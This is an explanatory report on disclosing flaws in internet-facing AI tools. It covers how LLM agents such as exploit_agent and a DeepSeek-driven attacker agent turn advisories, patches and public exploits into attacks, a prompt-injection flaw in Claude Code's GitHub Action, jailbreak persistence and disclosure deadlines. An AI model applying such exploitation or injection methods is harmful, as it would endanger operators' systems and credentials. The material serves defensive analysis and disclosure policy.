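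The source an operator uses for advisories can change how much warning they get by days. LMDeploy's own repository published the flaw 84 hours before the first recorded attempt, NVD 30 hours before, and GitHub's main database only 12 and a half hours before. For Marimo, a tool that matches software against CVE numbers could not have raised an alarm until almost 10 hours after the attacker had connected. It is therefore safer to follow the repositories of the few AI projects that face the internet, as well as a general feed. The KEV catalogue is too slow for this purpose. CISA gave federal agencies until May 7, four weeks after the attack, to deal with the Marimo flaw. The catalogue does help an operator decide which old flaws to fix first.

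Keeping a service off the open internet protects it even against flaws that nobody has found yet. A firewall rule or a login in front of the whole application would have stopped a stranger from using any of these three flaws. PraisonAI's newer server accepts connections only from the same machine unless the operator changes the setting, and it can require a key. A firewall doesn't stop an attacker who is already inside the network, and the browser flaw in Ray shows that a web page can sometimes get past one too. Colleagues who work remotely also need another way in.

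Some services have to be public, such as one that lets customers send pictures to a model. The operator can require customers to log in, but a customer could be an attacker, or an attacker could steal a customer's password. The operator can also limit which systems the server can connect to, since a model server normally needs to reach only the places where it stores its models and sends its logs. Amazon's cloud offers a stricter version of its credentials service, which requires a preliminary step that an attacker could not carry out through the LMDeploy flaw. Sysdig considers switching to it the most useful defense against this kind of flaw for the effort involved. Operators can also turn off features they don't use, such as Marimo's command line or LMDeploy's handling of pictures.

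Limiting credentials reduces what an attacker gains from a successful attack. A notebook that only reads one set of data needs a key to that data, not to the whole cloud account. Keys that expire within hours are better than permanent ones, although an attacker can keep collecting new keys until the flaw is fixed. Stolen credentials are valuable because they look legitimate. In 43.9% of the incidents that Rapid7 investigated in 2025, the intruder got in through a valid account without a second login check, compared with 24.6% through a software flaw.

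As with Langflow, patching doesn't revoke keys that an attacker has already copied. Any server that was both vulnerable and reachable after the advisory therefore needs new credentials, even if its logs look clean. PraisonAI's logs are little help because an intruder's successful request looks the same as a legitimate one. Clark recommends watching traffic at the network's edge instead, and checking model providers' bills for unexplained use from May 11, 2026 onwards.

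## AI agents that turn advisories and patches into attacks

Someone has to turn an advisory into a working attack before attackers can use it. For example, whoever scanned for Langflow's flaw 20 hours after the advisory came out first had to write a scanning template. AI agents, which are language models that can run programs, read web pages and act on the results, can now do much of this work. A published description is therefore useful to more attackers than before, including some who would not understand it. How much it helps them depends on how good the agent is.

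### What the description added in 2024

Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, tested an agent on 15 flaws that were already public. Fourteen had CVE numbers and one came from an academic paper. The flaws included weaknesses in WordPress plugins and Python packages, but none was in a tool for building or running AI. The researchers installed the vulnerable software in an isolated environment and gave the agent a browser, a command line and web search. They let it try each flaw five times and checked by hand whether it had succeeded.

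| Model or tool | CVE description supplied | Flaws exploited, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Yes | 13 (87%) |
| GPT-4 | No | 1 (7%) |
| GPT-3.5 and eight open models | Yes | 0 |
| Two vulnerability scanners | Not applicable | 0 |

The set is small, so GPT-4's true success rate with descriptions could be anywhere from about 60% to 98%, but chance can't explain the gap between 13 successes with descriptions and 1 without. Memory doesn't explain it either, because eleven of the flaws became public after the end of GPT-4's training data, and it exploited nine of those with the description. With descriptions, it failed on only two flaws. It couldn't operate the website's menus for one, and the detailed description of the other was in Chinese, which may have confused it.

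Without the descriptions, GPT-4 still identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases, but it exploited only one. If the descriptions had only helped it find the flaw, it should have exploited about four of those five. So they seem to have helped with the attack as well, though five cases is a small sample. The agent could also search the web, and a CVE description makes other people's write-ups easier to find, as it would for a real attacker.

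Each run of the agent cost $3.52 on average and 40% of runs succeeded, so a working exploit cost about $8.80. Fang and colleagues compare this with $25 for a human expert, but they assumed the expert would take half an hour at $50 an hour and did not time one.

The descriptions let GPT-4 exploit at least 12 more flaws, but GPT-3.5 and the open models failed even with them. An agent good enough to find flaws by itself would gain less than GPT-4 did, because it would often succeed without the descriptions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that, in a follow-up, members of the same group used teams of agents to exploit unpublished flaws.

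Models have improved a lot since GPT-4, and the 7% is probably the more outdated of the two figures. In April 2026 a team called Xint Code published a flaw affecting nearly every version of Linux since 2017 that it had found in a one-hour AI scan. Even when an agent can find flaws on its own, a publication saves time and money because it narrows the search from a whole program to a few changed lines and confirms that there is a flaw to find.

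### Starting from a patch or a rumour

The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* covers an experiment by Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at the internet company Cloudflare. The maintainers of React, a widely used tool for building websites, had released several security patches. Anand used a language model to help turn the code changes into a working exploit in 30 minutes. According to The Decoder, this used to take experienced specialists days.

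Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, on finding an exploit with AI agents "just by knowing roughly what it was about", before any public patch existed. Someone who has heard a rumour of a flaw knows which program to examine and that the search will pay off. An agent looking through a program at random has no such assurance and may spend its budget on sound code.

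Both are single demonstrations by people with deep knowledge of software, who could recognise a promising lead and steer the model towards it. People are also more likely to write about such experiments when they succeed. The accounts show that 30 minutes, or a rumour, can be enough, but they don't show how often such attempts succeed.

In late August 2026, two flaws in print management software from the Australian company PaperCut became public, and security researchers used AI to build working attacks within a day, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*. Four days after the disclosure, a security company saw an attacker hitting hundreds of organisations. Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* treats the attacker's use of language models as a fact. *Google scopre exploit_agent*, from Italy's Cybersecurity360, points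 out that this is the analysts' judgement, since a quick exploit doesn't prove that a model wrote it.

A better test would give one agent the same set of recent flaws several times, first with no information, then with a rumour, an advisory, a patch and last with published attack code, and record the successes and costs each time. Fang and colleagues tested two of these conditions. The others matter because maintainers have some control over which information an attacker gets.

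### An attacker's system on an exposed server

On November 16, 2026, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a system called exploit_agent, which its researchers had found on a server that the operator had left open to the internet. The system used several language models, some from outside providers and some running locally. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), the fullest account, describes how it compared popular web applications before and after their makers announced patches, looked for the flaw each patch had fixed, drafted an exploit and ran it. Google says this is the first time it has seen attackers automate the whole sequence "without a human in the loop".

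The server also held data stolen from victims and scripts for use after a break-in, including one that removed back doors left by rival attackers. Victim records suggested that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Comments in a configuration file were in Russian, which is weak evidence of the operator's identity.

Google's evidence shows that somebody built the system and connected it to real targets, but it is less clear how well the system worked. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google gives no number of affected organisations and doesn't establish that an exploit written by the system led to the stolen data. The operator may have taken the data by older methods, since the server also held scripts for guessing passwords. One of the comments calls exploit_agent a "pilot", which suggests a trial. Kelli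 Vanderlee, one of the report's writers, went further, telling Information Age that this was the first case in which an attacker automated every step "to gain unauthorised access to organisations". That phrase could refer to the attacker's aim or to the result.

There is no sign that exploit_agent attacked AI software. The only program named among the code it examined is Spectra, a WordPress plugin, and Cybersecurity360 points out that examining the code doesn't mean the operator found a usable flaw in it. The method isn't specific to websites, though. Langflow's maintainers published their fix in the public code eight days before GitHub's advisory, and a system like exploit_agent could have read it there.

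Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) presents the finding alongside the company's own AI security product, which gives Google a commercial interest in the subject. The exposed server is still much better evidence than a quick attack, because the researchers could examine the tool itself.

Attackers who can't build such a system can download an agent made for penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their own systems. The best known is ARTEX, which appeared on GitHub in July 2026. Its developer withdrew it on October 8 after reports of abuse, but copies still circulate. According to Hindustan Times, the FBI warned on November 13 that some ARTEX intrusions had taken less than three hours from choosing a target to gaining administrator-level control. The FBI's figures don't show how often ARTEX worked from a newly published flaw.

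### An agent that tried Langflow

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a case from May 2026 in which a Chinese-speaking attacker used an agent running on a DeepSeek model against targets that included AI software. When asked to share some files, the agent exposed the attacker's whole working folder to the internet, and Unit 42 read the agent's logs.

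The agent chose CVE-2026-33017, the Langflow flaw from March, and downloaded a published exploit. It found 84 Langflow servers and identified one vulnerable target. The attack failed because the server had no public workflow that the agent could use and did not log visitors in automatically. The agent then gave up on Langflow, concluding that too few people used it.

The agent then looked for a better flaw, judging candidates partly by how many GitHub stars their published exploits had, and chose one in n8n, another tool for building automated workflows. Three of the servers it checked ran vulnerable versions, but the exploit needed a publicly accessible page, and the owners had put theirs behind a login. The agent tried more than 50 other servers without success, and the recovered log ends there.

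The same person did better by hand than with the agent. They ran commands on 11 Marimo servers through the flaw that Sysdig's decoys had recorded in April, and took data from three organisations through a flaw in Citrix network equipment. The comparison is not quite even, because the Marimo flaw is much easier to use than either flaw the agent picked. The 11 servers also matter because they were presumably real machines, unless some were decoys like Sysdig's.

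Unit 42 says the agent did hundreds of hours of manual targeting analysis in minutes. That estimate seems too high for a search that sampled about 100 n8n addresses and probed roughly 40. The company's claim that the agent failed by a narrow margin is better supported, because the owners' settings stopped it and other owners choose weaker settings.

The logs also show what the attacker read, a record that investigators of the earlier cases lacked. The agent recorded its searches, its choice of exploit and its reasons, so investigators don't have to infer from timing that it relied on published work. However, it used ready-made code rather than writing an exploit from a description, so the case is evidence about the danger of published exploits rather than of advisories.

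Both exploit_agent and this agent were discovered because their operators left servers open. More careful operators would not appear in either company's findings, so the two cases may make such attackers seem more careless than they are.

### Exploits that don't work

Language models also produce a lot of attack code that fails. Two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, became public in October 2026, and the official fix came out on October 21. Hundreds of supposed exploits that did nothing then appeared online, and security teams had to test them. According to Google, language models also give attackers invented details and even targets that don't exist.

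The PHP flaws caused less harm than many people had feared. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reports that details had leaked two days early and that attempts to use the flaws began within hours of the fix. About three weeks later, there had been millions of attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. An exploit that works in a demonstration may fail on a live server with different settings. The alarm also led many owners to patch quickly or take their sites offline, which partly explains the low number. Some break-ins may still come to light.

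Google's statistics don't establish how much difference AI agents have made. Google concludes in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (September 2026) that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Help Net Security reports that disclosures and exploits each nearly doubled between January and August. If so, the chance that attackers would exploit any particular published flaw stayed about the same, though operators had roughly twice as many flaws to deal with.

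### Whether agents help as much with attacks on models

These experiments and incidents all involve ordinary software. Attacks on AI models more often start from research papers, which would probably help an agent less than advisories and patches do, at least when the attack requires computing power.

An agent attacking software can install the vulnerable version, then test and correct its exploit as many times as necessary. An attacker can do the same with a model that anyone can download, as the researchers who beat KataGo did. To attack a hosted service, the agent has to test its exploit either on the provider's system, where failed attempts may get the account blocked, or on a proxy model that may behave differently.

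Comparing versions is also much less useful for AI models than for software. A software patch may change ten lines, and those lines show where the flaw is. Retraining can change almost every number in a model, and the changes don't show which weakness the developer wanted to remove. Outsiders can't see the numbers in a hosted model.

Some attacks also need a lot of computing. An agent could have more quickly written the training code for the program that beat KataGo, but running it would have taken just as long.

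Agents will probably help attackers most with engineering, such as adapting a published procedure, as Kaspersky did, or building tools, which Konstantin Berlin considered the hard part of evading a detector. Agents now do this kind of programming well, so a criminal who ignored such papers because they took too much effort to use might reconsider.

Amateurs could already copy published attack prompts without help, but an agent can vary them. Simple rewording software revived some blocked prompts in the 2023 jailbreak study, and a current agent can also read the model's refusal and change its approach. CAISI's automated search for new attacks on GLM-5.2 did something similar, though only in a test. When Google searched the web in early 2026, criminals were making little use of published injection research, but agents may change that.

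### Defenders with the same agents

Some defenders already use agents to find flaws before attackers do. The system built by the security company depthfirst found the Langflow flaw before any known attack. Researchers at the company Calif found the PHP flaws with a model's help, although a person decided where to look. Maintainers also have advantages over outsiders, such as knowing the code and receiving private reports first.

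That last advantage may be shrinking. Anand reported a serious flaw in an online shop in April 2026 and learned that ten other people had reported it within six weeks. If that many people found and reported it, attackers may have found it too.

Anand advises development teams to have language models examine every patch, scan the outside code the teams depend on, and check that installed patches work. That last step would have helped the Langflow users who installed release 1.8.2, which lacked the promised fix. An agent could run the public exploit against a copy of each new release before an operator relies on the version number.

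Finding and fixing flaws faster does not protect operators who haven't installed the fixes, and each fix gives attackers another pair of versions to compare. Suppose an operator installs ten serious patches a year and takes 20 days over each, for a total of 200 days of exposure. If the maintainers' agents double the number of patches, the operator has to install each one in 10 days to keep that total from rising. The extra patches also remove flaws that attackers might have found on their own, a benefit that grows as agents get better at finding unpublished flaws. Agents could help operators keep up by testing each upgrade on a copy of the system to see whether it breaks anything.

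India's cybersecurity agency asked organisations in May 2026 to fix known, actively exploited flaws on internet-facing systems "within 12 hours where feasible". Organisations that can't patch that quickly can still watch for attacks, because Google says attackers' agents give up stealth for speed and leave traces in traffic and code. But an ARTEX intrusion can be over in three hours, which may be before anyone responds to an alarm, so restricting what a server can reach is safer than relying on one.

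Some systems will never get a fix. Older versions of PHP, for example, received no official one. The refrigeration company Danfoss said most of the French supermarket systems that failed in an October 2026 cyberattack were older models that no longer received patches. Owners of such equipment can only disconnect it from the internet or replace it.

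## How much to publish, and when

On April 29, 2026, Microsoft researchers privately told Anthropic that its Claude Code GitHub Action could leak stored credentials. Anthropic released a fix on May 5, and Microsoft published its findings on June 5, following the intended order for coordinated disclosure.

Projects that use the tool often give it keys to other services. Microsoft (2026) reports that its researchers began investigating after they saw people trying prompt injections on several vendors' AI tools in public GitHub projects. Neither Microsoft nor MITRE, which lists the case as an exercise, mentions an attacker using this flaw.

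Publication was still useful after the repair because other companies sell similar tools. Microsoft advises never giving an AI agent all three of these abilities at once: reading strangers' text, accessing secrets, and changing things or sending data out. Anyone who runs an agent can apply that rule, regardless of who made the agent.

Neither account gives a CVE number for the flaw. If it has none, a scanner that looks up CVE numbers would not have warned anyone still running an old version.

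### How far a fix reaches

The Claude Code case was fairly easy. GitHub normally downloads this kind of tool again for each run, so projects that follow the current release would have received the fix automatically. Projects set to use an exact older version, a common precaution against tampered updates, would have kept the flaw until someone changed the setting. The provider of a hosted service can fix a flaw for every customer at once, so publishing it afterwards gives attackers little to use.

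Deciding when to publish is harder when each user has to update the software. Microsoft published 31 days after the fix. The two estimates of median patching time for software in general are 20 days and 43 days, so a 31-day delay would protect more than half of operators by the first estimate and fewer than half by the second.

Weaknesses in a trained model are hard to fix. Retraining and filters often stop only the known versions of an attack, as with the Go program KataGo and the 2023 jailbreaks, and they don't reach copies that people have already downloaded. Publishing such a weakness may never become safe, so waiting for a fix could mean never publishing.

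### The case for detail

Operators need details of a flaw to decide whether it affects them and what to switch off until they can patch it. Details also let outsiders check a fix, as researchers did when they ran the public proof of concept against Langflow 1.8.2.

A second argument is that secrecy protects little, because other people will find the same flaw. Several researchers independently found the weaknesses in Ray and Langflow. In spring 2026, according to The Decoder, Hyunwoo Kim agreed with the distributors of Linux to keep a flaw called Dirty Frag quiet for five days while they prepared patches. Other people had independently found the same class of flaw and published it within hours. No distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day.

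Publicity, or the threat of it, can also make a vendor repair a flaw it would otherwise leave. This is why finders set fixed deadlines, after which they publish whether or not a fix exists. The evidence from AI software is mixed. Anyscale added a login to Ray about two years after the weakness became public, and two criminal campaigns had started by then. But private reporting alone can also leave flaws unrepaired or undisclosed for a long time. In November 2026, Anthropic had still not disclosed some serious flaws that it had reported to the maintainers of other software more than 90 days earlier, even though its own deadline had passed.

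### The case for restraint

Attackers can act on a publication within hours, as Sysdig's decoys showed, while most operators take weeks to patch. The Decoder reported that Iranian attackers were using a Linux flaw to take over servers within days of the team Xint Code publishing it in April 2026. Even if some criminals would have found these flaws on their own, so many would probably not have found them in the same week.

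Restraint makes even more sense when defenders have no patch to install. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) gives an example from outside computing. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete fix was to replace the whole lock system in each building. The researcher came from computer security, where most flaws are cheap to fix, and had followed that field's habits. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

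### When publication favours attackers

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that whether publication helps attackers or defenders more depends on the field. They say the benefit to attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can understand and apply it. The benefit to defenders depends on whether they already knew of the problem, how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to spread.

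Ordinary software does well on these tests because maintainers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs update themselves. Attackers can also find software flaws fairly easily on their own. Shevlane and Dafoe think AI research does worse, and tentatively conclude that publishing it would harm security in a significant fraction of cases.

Their conclusion doesn't transfer directly to weaknesses in AI systems, because they were mainly writing about people using AI to do harm. In one of their examples, fraudsters imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The fraud relied on people's habit of trusting a familiar voice, which nobody can patch. A flaw in Langflow is an ordinary software flaw and belongs with the cases that favour publication, at least once a fix exists. The case for publishing may be even stronger for a weakness in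 a hosted service. A jailbreak for a downloadable model is closer to the master key, although a company running the model can put a filter in front of it.

They also describe a "Goldilocks zone" of attackers who are skilled enough to use a publication but not to make the discovery themselves. Publication helps these attackers most. GPT-4 was in this zone in the 2024 experiment because it could exploit most of the flaws only with a description.

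Publishing a flaw helps attackers who can exploit it from a description but couldn't find it themselves. Better AI agents add less skilled people to this group by helping them exploit described flaws, and remove the most capable attackers by helping them find flaws on their own. More people are probably joining the group than leaving it for now, since finding a flaw still takes more effort than exploiting a described one, but nobody seems to have measured either number.

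Shevlane and Dafoe reject an argument researchers sometimes make, that a paper does no harm because another group would soon publish the same thing. If every group reasons this way, everything gets published. The two suggest that researchers instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This doesn't answer the stronger argument that secrecy is pointless because criminals will find the flaw themselves.

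### Five ways to publish less, and what they cost

Private reporting hinders attackers the most and burdens operators the least, as long as the vendor acts. If the vendor doesn't, operators stay exposed without knowing it. The vendor may also disagree that there is a flaw, as Anyscale did with Ray. A private report of a model weakness may reach too few people, because the same attack may work on other developers' models. The ring attack on KataGo also worked on Go programs by other developers, so a private report to KataGo's creator alone would have left them uninformed.

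Delaying publication gives a vendor time to write a fix and users time to install it. But with every extra week, it becomes more likely that somebody else has found the flaw, and the original finder usually can't tell whether this has happened.

An advisory could name the affected versions, the conditions that expose a server, and the temporary protections, but leave out the steps of an attack. Operators would lose some ability to look for signs of a past break-in. How much the omission would hinder attackers depends on the flaw. It would have done very little for Marimo, where the name of the unprotected feature was enough for an attacker. Leaving the working attack code out of Langflow's advisory might have delayed the first scan, but probably not for long, because the repaired code was already public.

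Some maintainers release a fix before they announce the flaw, hoping that users will install it before attackers notice. This works best for products that update automatically. For other software, releasing the fix first can be the worst order, because attackers with a system like exploit_agent can find the flaw by studying the code change before users know the update is urgent. A maintainer can avoid most of the problem by preparing the fix in a private copy of the code and releasing it together with the advisory.

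Withholding attack code makes attacks harder for the least skilled attackers, but it also takes away a test that defenders could run. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that skilled attackers can rebuild code from a detailed paper, so code matters most to those who can't. AI agents have made rebuilding easier, but ready-made code still attracts attackers, including the one whose agent Unit 42 investigated. Someone who finds a weakness could send the code to the vendor and a few trusted testers, then publish it after most operators have patched, though somebody would have to decide which testers to trust.

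A jailbreak prompt is itself the attack code, and the effect of withholding it is less obvious. The 2023 study suggested that an unpublished prompt may last longer against a hosted model. A published prompt, however, keeps working on every downloaded copy of an older model.

### Shorter deadlines

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, popularized the 90-day disclosure deadline that was usual for years. In November 2026, Project Zero and Anthropic both announced shorter deadlines for the flaws they report to other vendors. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) explains Project Zero's change, and Anthropic published *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) three days later.

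| Policy | Applies | Deadline for the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 2021 to November 2026 | 90 days, plus 30 for users to install the fix |
| Project Zero | From November 13, 2026 | 90 days, fixed or not |
| Project Zero | From February 2, 2027 | 60 days, fixed or not |
| Project Zero | From January 3, 2028 | 30 days, fixed or not |
| Anthropic | Reports before January 1, 2027 | 90 days |
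| Anthropic | Reports from January 1, 2027 | 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest |

Both give the same main reason, which is that AI models make it more likely that several people will find the same flaw. Project Zero adds that its researchers now find several flaws a week in programs where they used to find a few a year, so they can no longer negotiate with the vendor over each one. The team will still track whether vendors have fixed the flaws it reports, but this won't affect the publication date.

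The two organisations disagree about what to do after a fix. Silvanovich writes that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so holding back the details gives users a false sense of secrecy. Project Zero has therefore dropped its extra 30 days. Users still have 80 days before the details appear if the vendor fixes a flaw on day 10 of the 90, but only five if the fix comes on day 85. Anthropic will still wait after a patch before sharing full technical details, but for 30 days instead of 45.

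Project Zero's reasoning is strongest for open-source programs, where anyone can read the patch. Anthropic's delay is more useful when the code is hard to read, or when an attacker needs more than the patch to build a working exploit. In either case, the delay also withholds details that security teams use to detect attacks.

They also differ on severity. Silvanovich argues that a flaw's severity affects the harm it can do but not the chance that an attacker will find it. That may be true of a single search through a program's code, but attackers choose where to search, and they presumably prefer places where a flaw would be valuable. Anthropic's approach also lets a maintainer with limited time fix the worst problems first. But somebody has to rate each flaw, and the vendor may dispute the rating.

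Vendors told Project Zero that an immediate change could expose users to unfixed flaws. They also warned that they might fix the flaws it reported before more serious ones reported by others, or give up on deadlines they could not meet. In response, Project Zero adopted a gradual schedule.

A rough calculation shows why the vendors' first objection matters. In Himanshu Anand's online shop example, ten other people had reported the flaw in six weeks. Suppose honest researchers find a flaw at that rate, and one criminal finds it for every 100 honest researchers. If criminals find it at random times, at an average rate of *r* a day, the chance that at least one has it within *t* days is 1 − e^(−*rt*). That is 19% if the vendor needs 90 days to fix the flaw and 7% if it needs 30.

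If the vendor misses a 30-day deadline, however, the details are published without a fix and the chance is close to 100%. Compared with a vendor that always takes 90 days, the shorter deadline therefore reduces the average risk only if at least about 87% of vendors meet it. With one criminal for every ten honest finders, the chance is 88% at 90 days and 51% at 30 days, and the shorter deadline reduces the average risk if at least about 24% of vendors meet it.

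So the dispute over deadlines depends largely on how many criminals are finding the same flaws, which nobody outside criminal groups can count. The shop flaw was probably easier to find than most, so the rate in this example may be too high, which would make the vendors' case stronger than it appears from the calculation.

Critics also doubt that maintainers can cope. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes the researcher Marcus Hutchins, who expects that maintainers "are just going to burn out and give up". It also reports that VulnCheck has counted 100,000 flaws discovered so far in 2026, more than double the total for 2025. Anthropic says it will include a patch or a temporary protection with its reports where possible, and agree on a pace before sending many reports to one project. That should help, but a volunteer still has to check a patch that a company's AI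 model wrote.

In Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*, Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys defends the shorter deadline. He calls the vendors' objection fair but says the alternative was "letting attackers set the deadline". He adds that an organisation that patches once a month is now slower than disclosure.

A 30-day deadline would have changed little in the two AI cases with the clearest dates. Anthropic repaired its tool in six days, and Langflow's maintainers added a fix to their code 13 days after the private report. Langflow's fix was not yet in an official release when the advisory came out, and a deadline for the vendor would not have changed that.

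Both policies allow exceptions. Anthropic publishes after seven days if attackers are already using a flaw, and agrees a separate timetable for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure. Project Zero has occasionally made exceptions for hardware flaws, including Spectre and Meltdown, which affect processors. Neither announcement covers weaknesses in trained models, for which both 30 and 90 days may be unrealistic.

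### Rules for weaknesses in AI products

Anthropic's new deadlines apply to flaws it finds in other people's software, but generally not to flaws that outsiders report to it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. OpenAI also has separate rules for the two cases. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws that its staff and AI agents find in open-source and commercial software. When somebody reports a flaw in OpenAI's own products, the company keeps the report confidential until it has a fix or a "sufficient mitigation", then arranges a publication date with the finder. Allowing publication after mitigation is useful for prompt injection, which a provider can reduce but perhaps not eliminate. It also leaves OpenAI to judge what is sufficient.

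OpenAI generally assigns CVE numbers to flaws in software it distributes, but not to flaws on its own servers. Customers don't have to install a fix for a server flaw, so a number would be less useful to them. They might still want to know that their data was at risk before the flaw was fixed.

The CVE Program's current rules, the *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), took effect on August 25 and allow CVE numbers for AI systems. Since a 2024 revision, the organisations that assign numbers have not been allowed to refuse one just because a product is a cloud service or uses AI. If the responsible organisation declines, another can step in. But a CVE number suits a flaw with a definite location and a list of affected versions, and it is harder to say which version of a chatbot has a jailbreak or when the developer has fixed it.

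Some model weaknesses don't count as security flaws. OpenAI has a separate reward programme for safety problems, which accepts reports of outside text that can reliably hijack a user's agent, even if the problem isn't a conventional vulnerability. The programme excludes some general ways around the model's content rules, according to SecurityBrief UK. Someone who finds one of these jailbreaks has less reason to report it privately and may post it online.

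Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) address this gap in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They propose a standard form for reporting AI flaws, reporting programmes with a broad scope, and legal protection for researchers who follow the rules. They also want a way to send each report to every company it may affect, since jailbreaks often transfer between providers. This last proposal is the most useful for getting private reports to more people, but it would also put many unrepaired weaknesses in one place, which would need strong protection.

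Governments influence disclosure mostly through the databases that operators rely on. CISA is the only sponsor of the CVE Program, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*. The program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let AI companies that find flaws in bulk assign CVE numbers to the flaws they discover, under the existing rules. At a forum on July 30, 2026, participants told the CVE Program (2026) that the growing number of reports was straining every stage, from checking reports to assigning numbers. They also stressed that more flaws do not necessarily mean more risk.

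The US standards agency NIST will now add detail to only the highest-risk entries in its National Vulnerability Database, according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026). This weakens the case for vague advisories. If NIST no longer fills in the affected versions for most flaws, scanners depend on what the maintainer published and may give no warning when an advisory lacks precise versions.

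Government testers such as CAISI can more easily decide what to publish when they compare models, because a buyer can use a success rate without seeing the attack prompts. New attacks they discover are more sensitive. A tester can report them privately to the developer, but if the model is open-weight, the developer can protect only future releases.

### The mitigation in ATLAS

MITRE's catalogue lists only one mitigation against attackers searching for published weaknesses (AML.T0001), which is to reveal little about AI systems in production. It lists at least seven against prompt injection.

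The advice is for operators and does not recommend that researchers publish less. MITRE's own case study of the Claude Code flaw, added after the fix, describes how the researchers' attack worked.

An operator can follow the advice by leaving product names and versions out of job advertisements, conference talks and error messages. This takes little effort and may slow an attacker who has chosen a particular target, but not a scanner that tries every address. An open-source project that runs an AI agent in public can hardly hide which one it uses, so it has to limit what the agent can reach.
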